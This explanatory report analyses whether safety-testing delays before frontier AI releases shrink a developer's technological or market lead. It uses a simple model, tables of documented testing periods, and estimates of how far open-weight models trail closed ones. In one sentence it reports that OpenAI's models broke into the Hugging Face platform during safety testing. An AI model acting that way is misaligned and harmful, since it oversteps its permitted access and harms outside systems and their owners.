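# Do safety-motivated release delays erode a leader's technological lead?

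## What is a technological lead, and what does a release delay hold up?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. Before releasing a new one, a company usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The tests take weeks or months, during which competitors keep working. People disagree sharply about how much this delay hurts the company's competitive position.

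Some people count every month of testing as a month given to rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) that a policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership. He said rivals absorb innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is very valuable. Donald Trump had raised the same worry in May, when he called off the signing of an order under which developers would show new models to the government before release. He did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026). The order he signed on June 2 offers developers a voluntary scheme in which the government gets a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. The rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had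 wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The other side holds that rivals learn mostly from what the leader releases, so a delay does little to shrink the lead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) call AI knowledge "leaky" because competitors copy it, reverse-engineer it and train on it, and a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. Their paper is about the idea of a race with China, but the argument also applies to release delays, since competitors can learn much less from a model that nobody outside the company has used. The essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese developers advance mainly by borrowing from public American models, slower American releases might slow both countries and leave the American lead intact. Its evidence is mostly a handful of social media posts,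 and the author acknowledges speculating.

Zuckerberg and the two law professors agree that copying takes months. They disagree about whether those months start when the leader builds the model or when the leader releases it. The monetary cost of safety tests is a side issue here. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the tests might add a thousandth to the cost of a large model, about $25 million against $25 billion or more. That estimate doesn't cover how many weeks the tests take or what rivals do in that time.

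### From training to general release

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of data and then refines it for particular tasks, which is called post-training. The company's own staff then start using the model, often to help build the next one. This stage is called *internal deployment*. Around the same time, the developer and outside specialists test the model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its general release, which is called *pre-deployment testing*. Some developers then give chosen partners limited access. The last stage is general release, when any customer can use the model.

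Anthropic's Claude Mythos went through all of these stages in 2026. Anthropic began using a first version internally on February 24, according to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. On April 7 it gave a preview only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which has the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but routes risky requests to a weaker one. Before that launch, Anthropic ran internal safety evaluations and had both staff and outsiders attack the model, a company executive says in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

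That makes 42 days from first internal use to the partner release and another 63 to the public release, 15 weeks in all. Both endpoints are slightly uncertain. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Fable 5 was an update of the April preview, so Anthropic was still improving the model while holding it back. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which appeared after Fable's launch, still counts Mythos itself as unreleased.

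A safety delay falls between internal deployment and general release. It can come before the partners get access, as the government's 30 days do, or after, as most of Anthropic's wait did. During the delay, engineers can train the next model and staff can keep using the current one. A model can also affect outside systems during safety testing, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), which recounts the episode, also quotes testers who say they now get far less time with a model before its release.

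### Leads, delays and lags

A *technological lead* is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability, whether or not the leader has released it. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and keeps it secret, and its nearest rival will match it in July. The developer's lead in January is six months.

A *market lead* is the time during which the leader is the only one selling a given capability. If the same developer starts selling in April, its market lead is three months. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors arrive and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens that period. This is a serious complaint, but it concerns sales. A developer can lose half of its market lead and still be exactly as far ahead in what it can build,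 and people often switch between the two meanings when they argue publicly about "the lead".

A *release delay* is the time between a model being ready for use and its general release, such as the 15 weeks between Mythos's first internal use and Fable's launch. Development may continue during the delay. A *development pause* is a halt or slowdown in building the next model. OpenAI announced both at once in August 2026, when its evaluations of a coming model, Astra, could not rule out critical hacking abilities. It said it would test more before any release and slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions only the release. The companies also blur the distinction by using the word "pacing", which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls anodyne, while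 some give partners early access, some release more slowly and OpenAI pauses some of its work.

A pause stops the leader's own progress while rivals carry on, but a release delay by itself lets the leader keep developing. Some people who worry about AI dislike release delays for that reason. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against withholding a model from the public unless the developer also slows its development and internal use, because the delay otherwise widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else has.

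Rivals can catch up by learning from the leader's release or by reaching the same capability through their own work (*independent arrival*), and a release delay affects the two differently. On the day Anthropic announced its restricted preview of Mythos, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos, which almost nobody outside Anthropic had used. Just Security was referring to this kind of rival when it judged that restricting Mythos "only buys time".

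The *imitation lag* is the time between an innovator's release and a rival's matching product, where the rival learns from the release. Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, the first OpenAI model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did the same. However, researchers had speculated about the approach for years. If DeepSeek was already working on it before September, the four-month gap partly reflects independent work, and the release dates alone aren't enough to determine how much.

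Some firms choose to be *fast followers*, letting others go first and then matching them quickly. *AI Safety and Competition*, by the economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), presents a theoretical model in which the advantage of being first can push firms to deploy too early, but firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival needs access to the stronger model to do this. For that reason, *Beware delaying public deployment*, which warns against delays, concedes that public release shortens the leader's lead.

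An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download and run. Most of China's top models are open-weight, according to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, so the measured lag of open models behind closed ones often serves as a proxy for China's lag behind the United States.

### Why months, and why months are not points

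People in this debate quote leads in months, which makes them easy to compare with the length of a testing period. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, puts American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones and describes a lead of 12 to 24 months as desirable. But capability has no natural unit. Researchers measure it with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and they have to make some choices to convert those scores into months.

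The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. On a chart of best scores over time, with one curve for the leaders and one for the followers, the lag is the horizontal distance between the curves and the gap in points is the vertical distance. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged eight points.

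Eight points do not always correspond to four months. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also eight points apart, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. Part of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's lenient rule, which treats an open model as having caught up once it is plausibly as good. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag becomes six months. The rest comes from the frontier moving in jumps, with flat stretches between them. Suppose the best closed model comes out in August and nothing beats it until November. A rival that equals it in January is two months behind by Epoch's method, which counts from the end of the flat stretch. It is five months behind by the method of *How far behind are open models?*, which counts from the day a closed model first reached the score. Neither method is wrong, but how a 30-day test compares with "the lead" depends on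 which one is used.

The number of points a month represents also varies by test. On a benchmark of furniture assembly from photographs, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months while open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If the rise had been steady, seven months would equal about 36 percentage points. When progress speeds up, the same gap in points equals fewer months, even though the follower is no closer in ability.

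A larger problem is that these measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable systems, sometimes for safety reasons, and that its figure may therefore be too low. In the earlier example, the developer finishes its model in January and releases it in April, and a rival matches it in July. A chart of released models shows a lead of three months, although the technological lead was six. A release delay can therefore reduce the measured lead without changing what either company can build.

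### What other industries can add

AI developers have held back few models, and the best-documented cases are less than a year old. Chipmakers, aircraft builders and drug companies have raced to be first and copied rivals for decades, and drug companies have also faced compulsory testing. Their records can show how long imitation takes and how often the first firm stayed ahead. Three differences limit how far this evidence applies to AI.

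Patents are the clearest example of something that protects a lead during a delay. A drug company can spend years testing a molecule while a patent bars rivals from selling it. An AI developer relies mostly on secrecy and terms of use, and neither stops a competitor from developing the same capability independently.

A technological lead can also depend on factories and equipment. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest circuits on chips as technologies in which leaders stayed ahead for decades. Both require huge capital investment and manufacturing know-how that is hard to write down, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, public interfaces and researchers who change jobs. The contrast is real, but AI has more in common with those industries than it suggests. Training takes vast numbers of chips, so a rival that learns the method may still lack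 the hardware to use it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

AI models also succeed one another much faster than airliners or drugs, which sell for decades. The maker of an airliner or a drug can therefore absorb a year of extra tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later, on April 23. A 30-day test would take up more than half of that interval.

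## By what routes can a delay shrink or protect a lead?

How much of its lead a leader loses by delaying a release for a month of testing depends on what its rival does during that month. A rival that needs the release to copy it must also wait, while one building the same thing by its own methods keeps going. The small model below, developed for this reference, treats these two cases separately and then adds the ways a delay can slow the leader's next model.

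### When the rival arrives

Suppose the leader finishes a model at month 0. A rival would reach the same capability at month L by working independently, or m months after the model's release by learning from it. After DeepSeek released R1, for example, Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques, according to Arbel and Tokson.

Now let the leader hold its model back for d months. The rival gets there by whichever route is quicker, so it arrives at month

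min(L, d + m),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Because the leader had the capability at month 0, this is also its technological lead. A longer delay either pushes the rival's arrival back or, once L is the smaller number, makes no difference to it. A larger d can never bring the arrival forward. Through this route, then, a release delay cannot shorten the technological lead.

The market lead, by contrast, is min(L − d, m) months, the time the leader has the market to itself after it starts selling at month d. A short delay leaves this at m, because the copying rival starts later too. Once L − d drops below m, each further month of delay removes a month of exclusive sales. If d exceeds L, the market lead is negative and the rival is selling while the leader is still testing.

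Exclusive sales periods may already be short. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models frontier releases as a contest between two equal developers. When a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 percent of their combined annual revenue, each developer releases one to two months after the other, and the lead changes hands eight to twelve times a year. In the paper's data on actual releases, the leading developer's median frontier release came one week after a rival's. When gaps are this short, even a brief delay for testing can turn a market lead negative. But these gaps, like other measures based on release dates, are a poor guide to L.

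The published model most similar to this one is in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which compares ways of releasing an AI model that both attackers and defenders could use. Commey starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something comparable. In the equations, an actor gains the capability when it finds a substitute or learns to use the released model, whichever comes first. Commey treats the substitute date as random and uses the result to compare harms and benefits to society, whereas the model here uses fixed dates and tracks only the lead.

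### Launching as an invitation to imitate

A firm may have a commercial reason to delay a launch, which is to deter a rival from copying its technology. Mukherjee and Pennings (2003), in *Imitation, patent protection and welfare*, model a firm whose new technology will be obsolete by a known date and can be copied only after launch. The longer the firm waits, the less time the rival has to earn back the cost of copying, and after a long enough delay copying is no longer worthwhile.

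A numerical example, with invented figures and no interest, shows how this works. A product can be sold for the next ten years, and a patent protects it for eight years from launch. A firm earns 10 a year if it has the market to itself, and 4 a year if it shares the market with a rival, who also earns 4. Inventing around the patent costs the rival 20. If the firm launches immediately, the rival can copy the product and earn 40 over ten years, or 20 after its cost. It would earn only 8 by waiting for the patent to expire, so it copies, and the firm also earns 40. If the firm waits five years to launch, the rival could earn only 20 by copying, which just covers its cost, so it stays out. The firm then earns 10 a year for the remaining five years, or 50 in total, which is 10 more than it would have earned by launching immediately.

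In this example, the firm gains from delay only when copying costs between 16 and 32. At a cost of 8, it would have to wait until only two years remained and would earn 20, so it does better to launch at once and accept the competitor. Above 32, the rival does better to wait for the patent to expire and then use the technology free, so the firm has no reason to delay its launch. Mukherjee and Pennings prove that, in general, delay pays only when the cost of copying is intermediate. They also show that the firm can avoid the wait if it can sign an enforceable contract to license the technology to its rival at an agreed later date.

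The theory supports the idea that a launch can let a rival start catching up, but it is a weak guide to what AI developers will do. It assumes that the rival knows nothing until launch and never invents the technology independently, which amounts to setting L at infinity. If copying an AI model is cheap, the leader's best choice under the theory is to launch immediately. Mukherjee and Pennings also concede that evidence of such delays is hard to find, "for the obvious reason that nothing really happens".

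Secrecy can protect a lead even when rivals have nothing technical to learn. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in which two firms choose how fast to develop, and each sees the other's progress only when the other deploys, after a fixed lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In practice, rivals will learn about some progress before deployment, since companies brief governments, talk to journalists and give partners early access.

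### What a delay costs the next model

The analysis so far assumes that the leader keeps developing at full speed while it tests, but a delay can slow that work. Let p be the fraction of a release delay that carries over to the leader's next model. If p is 0.2, a five-month delay makes the next model one month late. If p is 1, the next model is five months late, as it would be if development had stopped completely during the delay.

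*Lost revenue* is the cost that gets the most attention. Jovanovic and Wang (2025), in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, explain why it matters so much where patents are weak. Only about 18 percent of American firms that do research seek any patent protection, according to surveys they cite. Without it, an innovator has to recover its investment before imitators enter the market and push down the price. This report calls that period the market lead, which starts at release because an unreleased product earns nothing. If a delay shortens the market lead, the developer may have less money for the chips that train its next model.

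Lost revenue from a delay may take a while to hurt the richest developers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its money on hand at about $131 billion. A month's revenue is therefore about $5.6 billion, or 4 percent of the money on hand. Delaying a model by a month would cost less than that, since the older models would stay on sale. Over several years Anthropic has less room for delay, because it has committed to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing, six times its money on hand, and needs either growing revenue or continued funding from investors to cover it. A smaller developer could run into the same problem within months.

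The filing also warns that safety assessments may lead Anthropic to delay, restrict or withhold models. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that a company's finance chief work out the effects of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, including which computing bills would continue and what the company would still owe its customers. Sharma offers this as a stress test and does not estimate the effects. If the developer has reserved chips to serve customers of the delayed model, it may be able to use some of them for research in the meantime, which would help the leader by lowering p.

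*Lost user feedback* is harder to measure. Customers try things that testers don't think of, and engineers learn from their complaints what to fix in the next version. Staff and selected partners can provide some of this feedback during a delay, but there are far fewer of them.

*Departing staff* can shrink a lead. Researchers who want to see their work in use may leave a company that delays releasing it. Losing them slows the leader, which raises p, and if the researchers who leave join a rival, L also falls. Jovanovic and Wang note that California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, bans contracts that stop employees from moving to a competitor, and they connect such bans with faster spread of ideas. That makes departures more damaging there, but it doesn't establish that release delays cause them.

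*Moving engineers to fixes* is the best-documented way a delay can shrink a lead. If testing turns up a fault, the people who can repair it are often the people who would otherwise be building the next model. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it slowed its training in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and many other research jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The company says the security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

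This is good evidence that safety work can affect the next model, but it doesn't provide a value for p. OpenAI was responding to dangers inside its own research systems, which it would have faced even if it had released its finished models on schedule. OpenAI also reports that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That figure doesn't measure lost time, and its similarity to the p of 0.2 used below is a coincidence.

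### Three cases with numbers

To combine the two effects, assume that a rival which reaches this model a month later also reaches its next model a month later. The leader's lead on the next model is then

min(L, d + m) − p × d.

Without a delay, it would be min(L, m). The table applies the formula to three invented cases, and the section on testing periods covers realistic values of L and d. All figures are in months.

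| Case | Lead with no delay | Technological lead with delay | Market lead with delay | Lead on next model, p = 0.2 | Lead on next model, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 6, m = 3, d = 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 3 |
| L = 6, m = 3, d = 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 2 |
| L = 2, m = 3, d = 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.4 | −1 |

When L is 6 and m is 3, the rival depends on the release. Delaying the release by one month delays the rival by one month but the leader's next model by only a fifth of a month. The lead grows from 3 months to 3.8, and the leader still gets three months of exclusive sales. More generally, when m is less than L, a delay of d months, up to L − m, produces a lead of m + (1 − p) × d, which is larger than m whenever p is less than 1.

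A four-month delay goes past that limit. The rival now arrives at month 6 without help from the release, so the last month of waiting adds nothing to the technological lead and sets the leader's next model back by 0.2 months. The lead on that model is still 5.2 months, well above the original 3. At this value of p, the leader would have to wait 15 months before that lead became smaller than with no delay. The market lead, however, has already dropped from three months to two.

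When L is 2 months and m is 3, the rival would arrive independently before it could copy anything, so a three-month delay doesn't slow it. The leader loses p × d, or 0.6 months, of its lead, and the rival starts selling a month before the leader does. The remaining lead is L − p × d whenever L is no greater than m. The usual complaint about testing is right for a developer with a rival this close, although the technological loss is only a fifth of the delay.

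The last column adds a full development pause to each release delay. When the rival depends on the release and the delay lasts one month, both companies lose a month and the lead stays at three months. If the delay lasts four months, the leader loses more time than the rival, and the lead shrinks to two months. Against the close rival, the leader falls a month behind on its next model. A leader can also pause development but release its finished model on time. If it did that for one month in the case with L at 6 and m at 3, its lead would drop from three months to two, because the rival would start copying on schedule. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI again combined a pause with a release delay in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra a week after pausing the training of its most advanced models.

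The gains in the table depend heavily on the assumption that the hold-up carries over to the rival's next model. That assumption is reasonable if the rival builds each model mainly from what it learned from the leader's last one. A rival with a strong research programme can work on its own next model while it waits, and lose little. If only a share h of the hold-up carries over, a short delay adds h × d to the lead and subtracts p × d, so it helps only when h is larger than p. If nothing carries over, even the one-month delay against a copying rival shortens the lead by a fifth of a month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a race between two countries, likewise finds that a follower erases a lead faster when it relies little on knowledge spreading from the leader.

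The rival may also make progress on its own version of the current model while it waits, which would leave it less to copy. Suppose a rival with L at 6 has done a sixth of the work after one month, and this shortens its three months of copying by a sixth. It then arrives at month 3.5 instead of month 4, so the one-month delay gains the leader half a month, before subtracting any slowdown in the leader's work on its next model. At a p of 0.2, the leader still comes out ahead, with a lead of 3.3 months on that next model. With a full pause, the leader loses half a month, so the tie in the table's first row holds only if the rival makes no progress while it waits.

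### Routes that do not wait for the release

The model assumes that a rival can learn from the leader only after release. Jovanovic and Wang cite a survey of 130 lines of business that lists how firms learn about competitors' new products and processes. Rivals need the product to take it apart, but they can often learn without it through conversations with the innovator's employees, publications, technical meetings and patent filings.

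AI developers have let knowledge out in the same ways. Arbel and Tokson recount that Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI used it to overtake Google. They also cite at least one known breach in which an intruder stole proprietary data from a major AI company. Frontier developers now publish less about their methods, but employees who change jobs can still take knowledge with them.

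In the table's four-month delay, if the rival learns as much from a leak in month 1 as it would from a release, it finishes at month 4 instead of month 6. The technological lead falls from six months to four, and the market lead disappears because the rival finishes on the day the leader starts selling. Most leaks would reveal less than a release, but theft of the model itself could reveal more, since the thief would have nothing left to copy.

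A rival with several routes to catching up can also expect to succeed sooner than it would by any one of them. In Commey's model, each route has a constant chance of success at any moment, independent of the others. If independent research and theft would each take a rival 12 months on average, the first success comes after 6 months on average. Estimating L from the rival's research alone therefore overstates the lead when the rival has other routes.

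Announcing a delay can also shrink a lead, because competitors can learn from the announcement what is possible. According to Arbel and Tokson, after OpenAI released o1, competitors redirected their efforts towards a target they now knew was achievable. A developer can reveal that kind of information without releasing a model, as OpenAI did with its August statement about Astra's hacking abilities. Rivals learned less from this statement than from o1, because it described what the model could do and gave no hint of how OpenAI had built it. But the more a developer discloses about why it is holding a model back, the more competitors learn. To protect its lead as fully as possible, a developer would have to keep its test results quiet, whereas governments and outside safety researchers ask for disclosure.

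## How do testing periods compare with the leads they might cost?

Outside testers usually get a new AI model for between three working days and three weeks before its release. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers have published since 2023. The testers include METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work models can do on their own; the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI); and SecureBio, which checks whether models could help someone misuse biology. Some developers also recruit red teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults.

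| Model | Release | Testers | Documented period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | About 7 months from first recruiting to launch |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red teamers | About 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) |
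| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The first two rows are not comparable with the rest because OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not state how long any of them had the model, and the GPT-4o figure is inferred from the dates of the whole red-teaming effort. The list also leaves out the many models with no published testing period, so it may not represent the industry. miclchen had Claude do the research and spot-checked the results.

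Official guidance asks for more time than most of these testers got. Under the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most of the large-scale risks it covers. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release and actively worked on it for three. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15 percent of the EU figure.

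### How much delay a test causes

A three-week test can delay a release by less than three weeks, because testers often start on an unfinished version while the developer is still training it. OpenAI's red teamers received GPT-4o in early March 2024, at various stages of training, and kept working until late June, about six weeks after the launch. The developer can also do other launch preparation, such as setting up servers and writing documentation, while the tests run.

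Suppose the tests start on the day the model is ready and take T days, and the developer then needs F days to repair what they turn up. The other launch work starts on the same day and takes W days. The tests delay the release by

max(0, T + F − W) days,

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. METR received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1, so T was 22 days. OpenAI released the model on August 7. If the other launch work needed all four weeks and METR's results called for no repairs, the test caused no delay. If the other work took only two weeks and OpenAI then waited for METR, the test cost eight days. Outsiders rarely know W, so they can't tell these cases apart.

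In some cases the launch date clearly took priority over testing. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026. Apollo declined to formally assess it because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time, and Anthropic released the model on February 5 without that assessment. Apollo's work probably didn't delay the release.

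A delay can also last much longer than any outside tester's access, because the developer runs its own tests and fixes problems itself. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). For Claude Mythos, they estimate 114 days between the end of training, which they assume was in mid-February, and the release of Fable 5. Neither figure measures safety delay alone, since a model usually needs post-training and other preparation before the developer can sell it.

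In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to run more security checks and strengthen its safeguards, KrASIA reported. Two weeks therefore seems a fair guess for an ordinary safety delay, though for many releases the true figure may be close to zero. The EU's period would add four weeks if nothing else happened in parallel. Delays of several months have occurred but are exceptional.

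### How far open-weight models trail

The best-studied leads are those of closed models over open-weight ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured how much later open models reached each level of its index than the leaders did, then averaged those delays. The gap sometimes closed altogether, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

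Epoch AI reported a four-month lag in May 2026, based on its day-by-day count. To count as caught up, an open model had to come out ahead in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the procedure changed and four months is well inside the earlier estimate's confidence interval.

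Lags also differ by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 the best of them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that summer by Britain's AISI, gave a somewhat shorter estimate. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used only a few networks. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but well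 below the strongest closed American models.

The longest estimates come from counting thresholds. Researchers set thresholds at regular intervals on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measure the time between the first closed model reaching a threshold and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same thresholds on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Applied to 17 benchmarks and about 110 crossings in 2026, this method puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions the organisers keep secret.

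The most likely reason for the difference is that developers can prepare for a public benchmark. Its questions may be in the training data, or engineers may train a model on very similar tasks to raise its score. Developers of open models seem to do more of this. Epoch also considers this plausible and warns that its figures may therefore understate the lag.

Some of the difference may come from flaws in the private tests. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, a private collection of hard mathematics problems, and this could have raised its models' scores. Both problems would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

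A change to a popular ranking supports the same conclusion as the private benchmarks. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60 percent of it. The gap between the leader and the best open model widened from 3 points to 12. That open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was not yet available to download, and the best open models that were available trailed by 26 points. However, Artificial Analysis replaced some of the old tests at the same time, so the choice of new tests may explain part of the wider gap.

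Researchers disagree about whether open models' lag behind closed models is growing. By the threshold count, it has grown since January 2025 on both public and private benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues find that open models now catch up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each, and find that this time has halved with every era. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six.

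Their trend deserves less weight than their individual measurements because it rests on a handful of catch-ups and on benchmarks they chose partly by taste. The individual measurements also depend on the method. In their scoring, o1-preview stayed ahead until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months, but the threshold count gives 4.3 months for the same closed model. They also still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although the open model Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

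All these figures are also of limited use to a developer considering a delay, because they measure the age of the closed models that open ones match today, not how long rivals will take to match the model the developer has just built. AISI cautions that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

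### How briefly one American developer leads another

Among the leading American companies, the gaps are much shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest stay, by o1, lasted a little over three months. First place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, and the median stay was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which uses Epoch's data. Using release dates, Cloutier and colleagues find a similar pace in the current era, with OpenAI and Anthropic together releasing a leading model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first era.

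The lead changed hands even faster in the autumn of 2026. When Artificial Analysis introduced its rebuilt index on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57, while Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. A day later Google's next model took first place with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic regained the lead in November with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had led on September 1 with 66, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), but that score isn't comparable because it came from an older version of the index.

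These dates exaggerate the turnover a little. Opus 5.5 led the new index for only one day because the index was one day old. A model can also lose first place to its own maker's next release, which leaves the company still ahead. And the leader on a combined index can trail on some of its tests. On October 27, six models held the top scores on the index's nine tests, and Opus 5.5 led on only three of the tests.

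Still, the gap between one ordinary Google release and the next was as long as the EU's testing period. Google introduced Argon on September 30 and Carbon on October 28, exactly four weeks later, and went from eight points behind the leader to one point ahead. A competitor that finished a model slightly better than Opus 5.5 at the start of October and tested it for 20 business days would have released it shortly before Carbon appeared.

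### Testing time as a share of the lead

The table below divides three delays by three leads. The leads are seven weeks (the median stay in first place), four months (Epoch's average lag for open models), and nine months (the middle of the range on private benchmarks).

| Release delay | Lead of 7 weeks | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| 20 business days (four weeks) | 57% | 23% | 10% |
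| Six months | 371% | 150% | 67% |

Each percentage is the share of its market lead that the leader would lose, assuming that the whole test delays the release and that the rival works independently and doesn't slow down. Above 100 percent, the rival starts selling first. The same four-week test would have taken up only 8 percent of GPT-4's year in first place, so the share of the lead lost to a fixed testing period has risen about sevenfold since then.

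The technological lead shrinks less. Against an independent rival, it shrinks only by p × d, the part of the delay that carries over to the leader's next model. With the invented value of 0.2 used earlier for p, a four-week test shortens the lead by about six days, which is 11 percent of a seven-week lead and 5 percent of a four-month one. A six-month delay shortens it by 36 days, about three-quarters of the shorter lead and 30 percent of the longer. The table's percentages apply to the technological lead only if development stops completely, so that p is 1.

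The table doesn't apply to a rival that has to copy the released model, because the delay makes that rival wait too. Nobody knows how much of the open models' lag comes from copying. It is safer to assume that American rivals work independently, since seven weeks is little time to study a competitor's model, train a new one and launch it. OpenAI had a nearly finished equivalent of Mythos in April 2026, which is also consistent with independent work.

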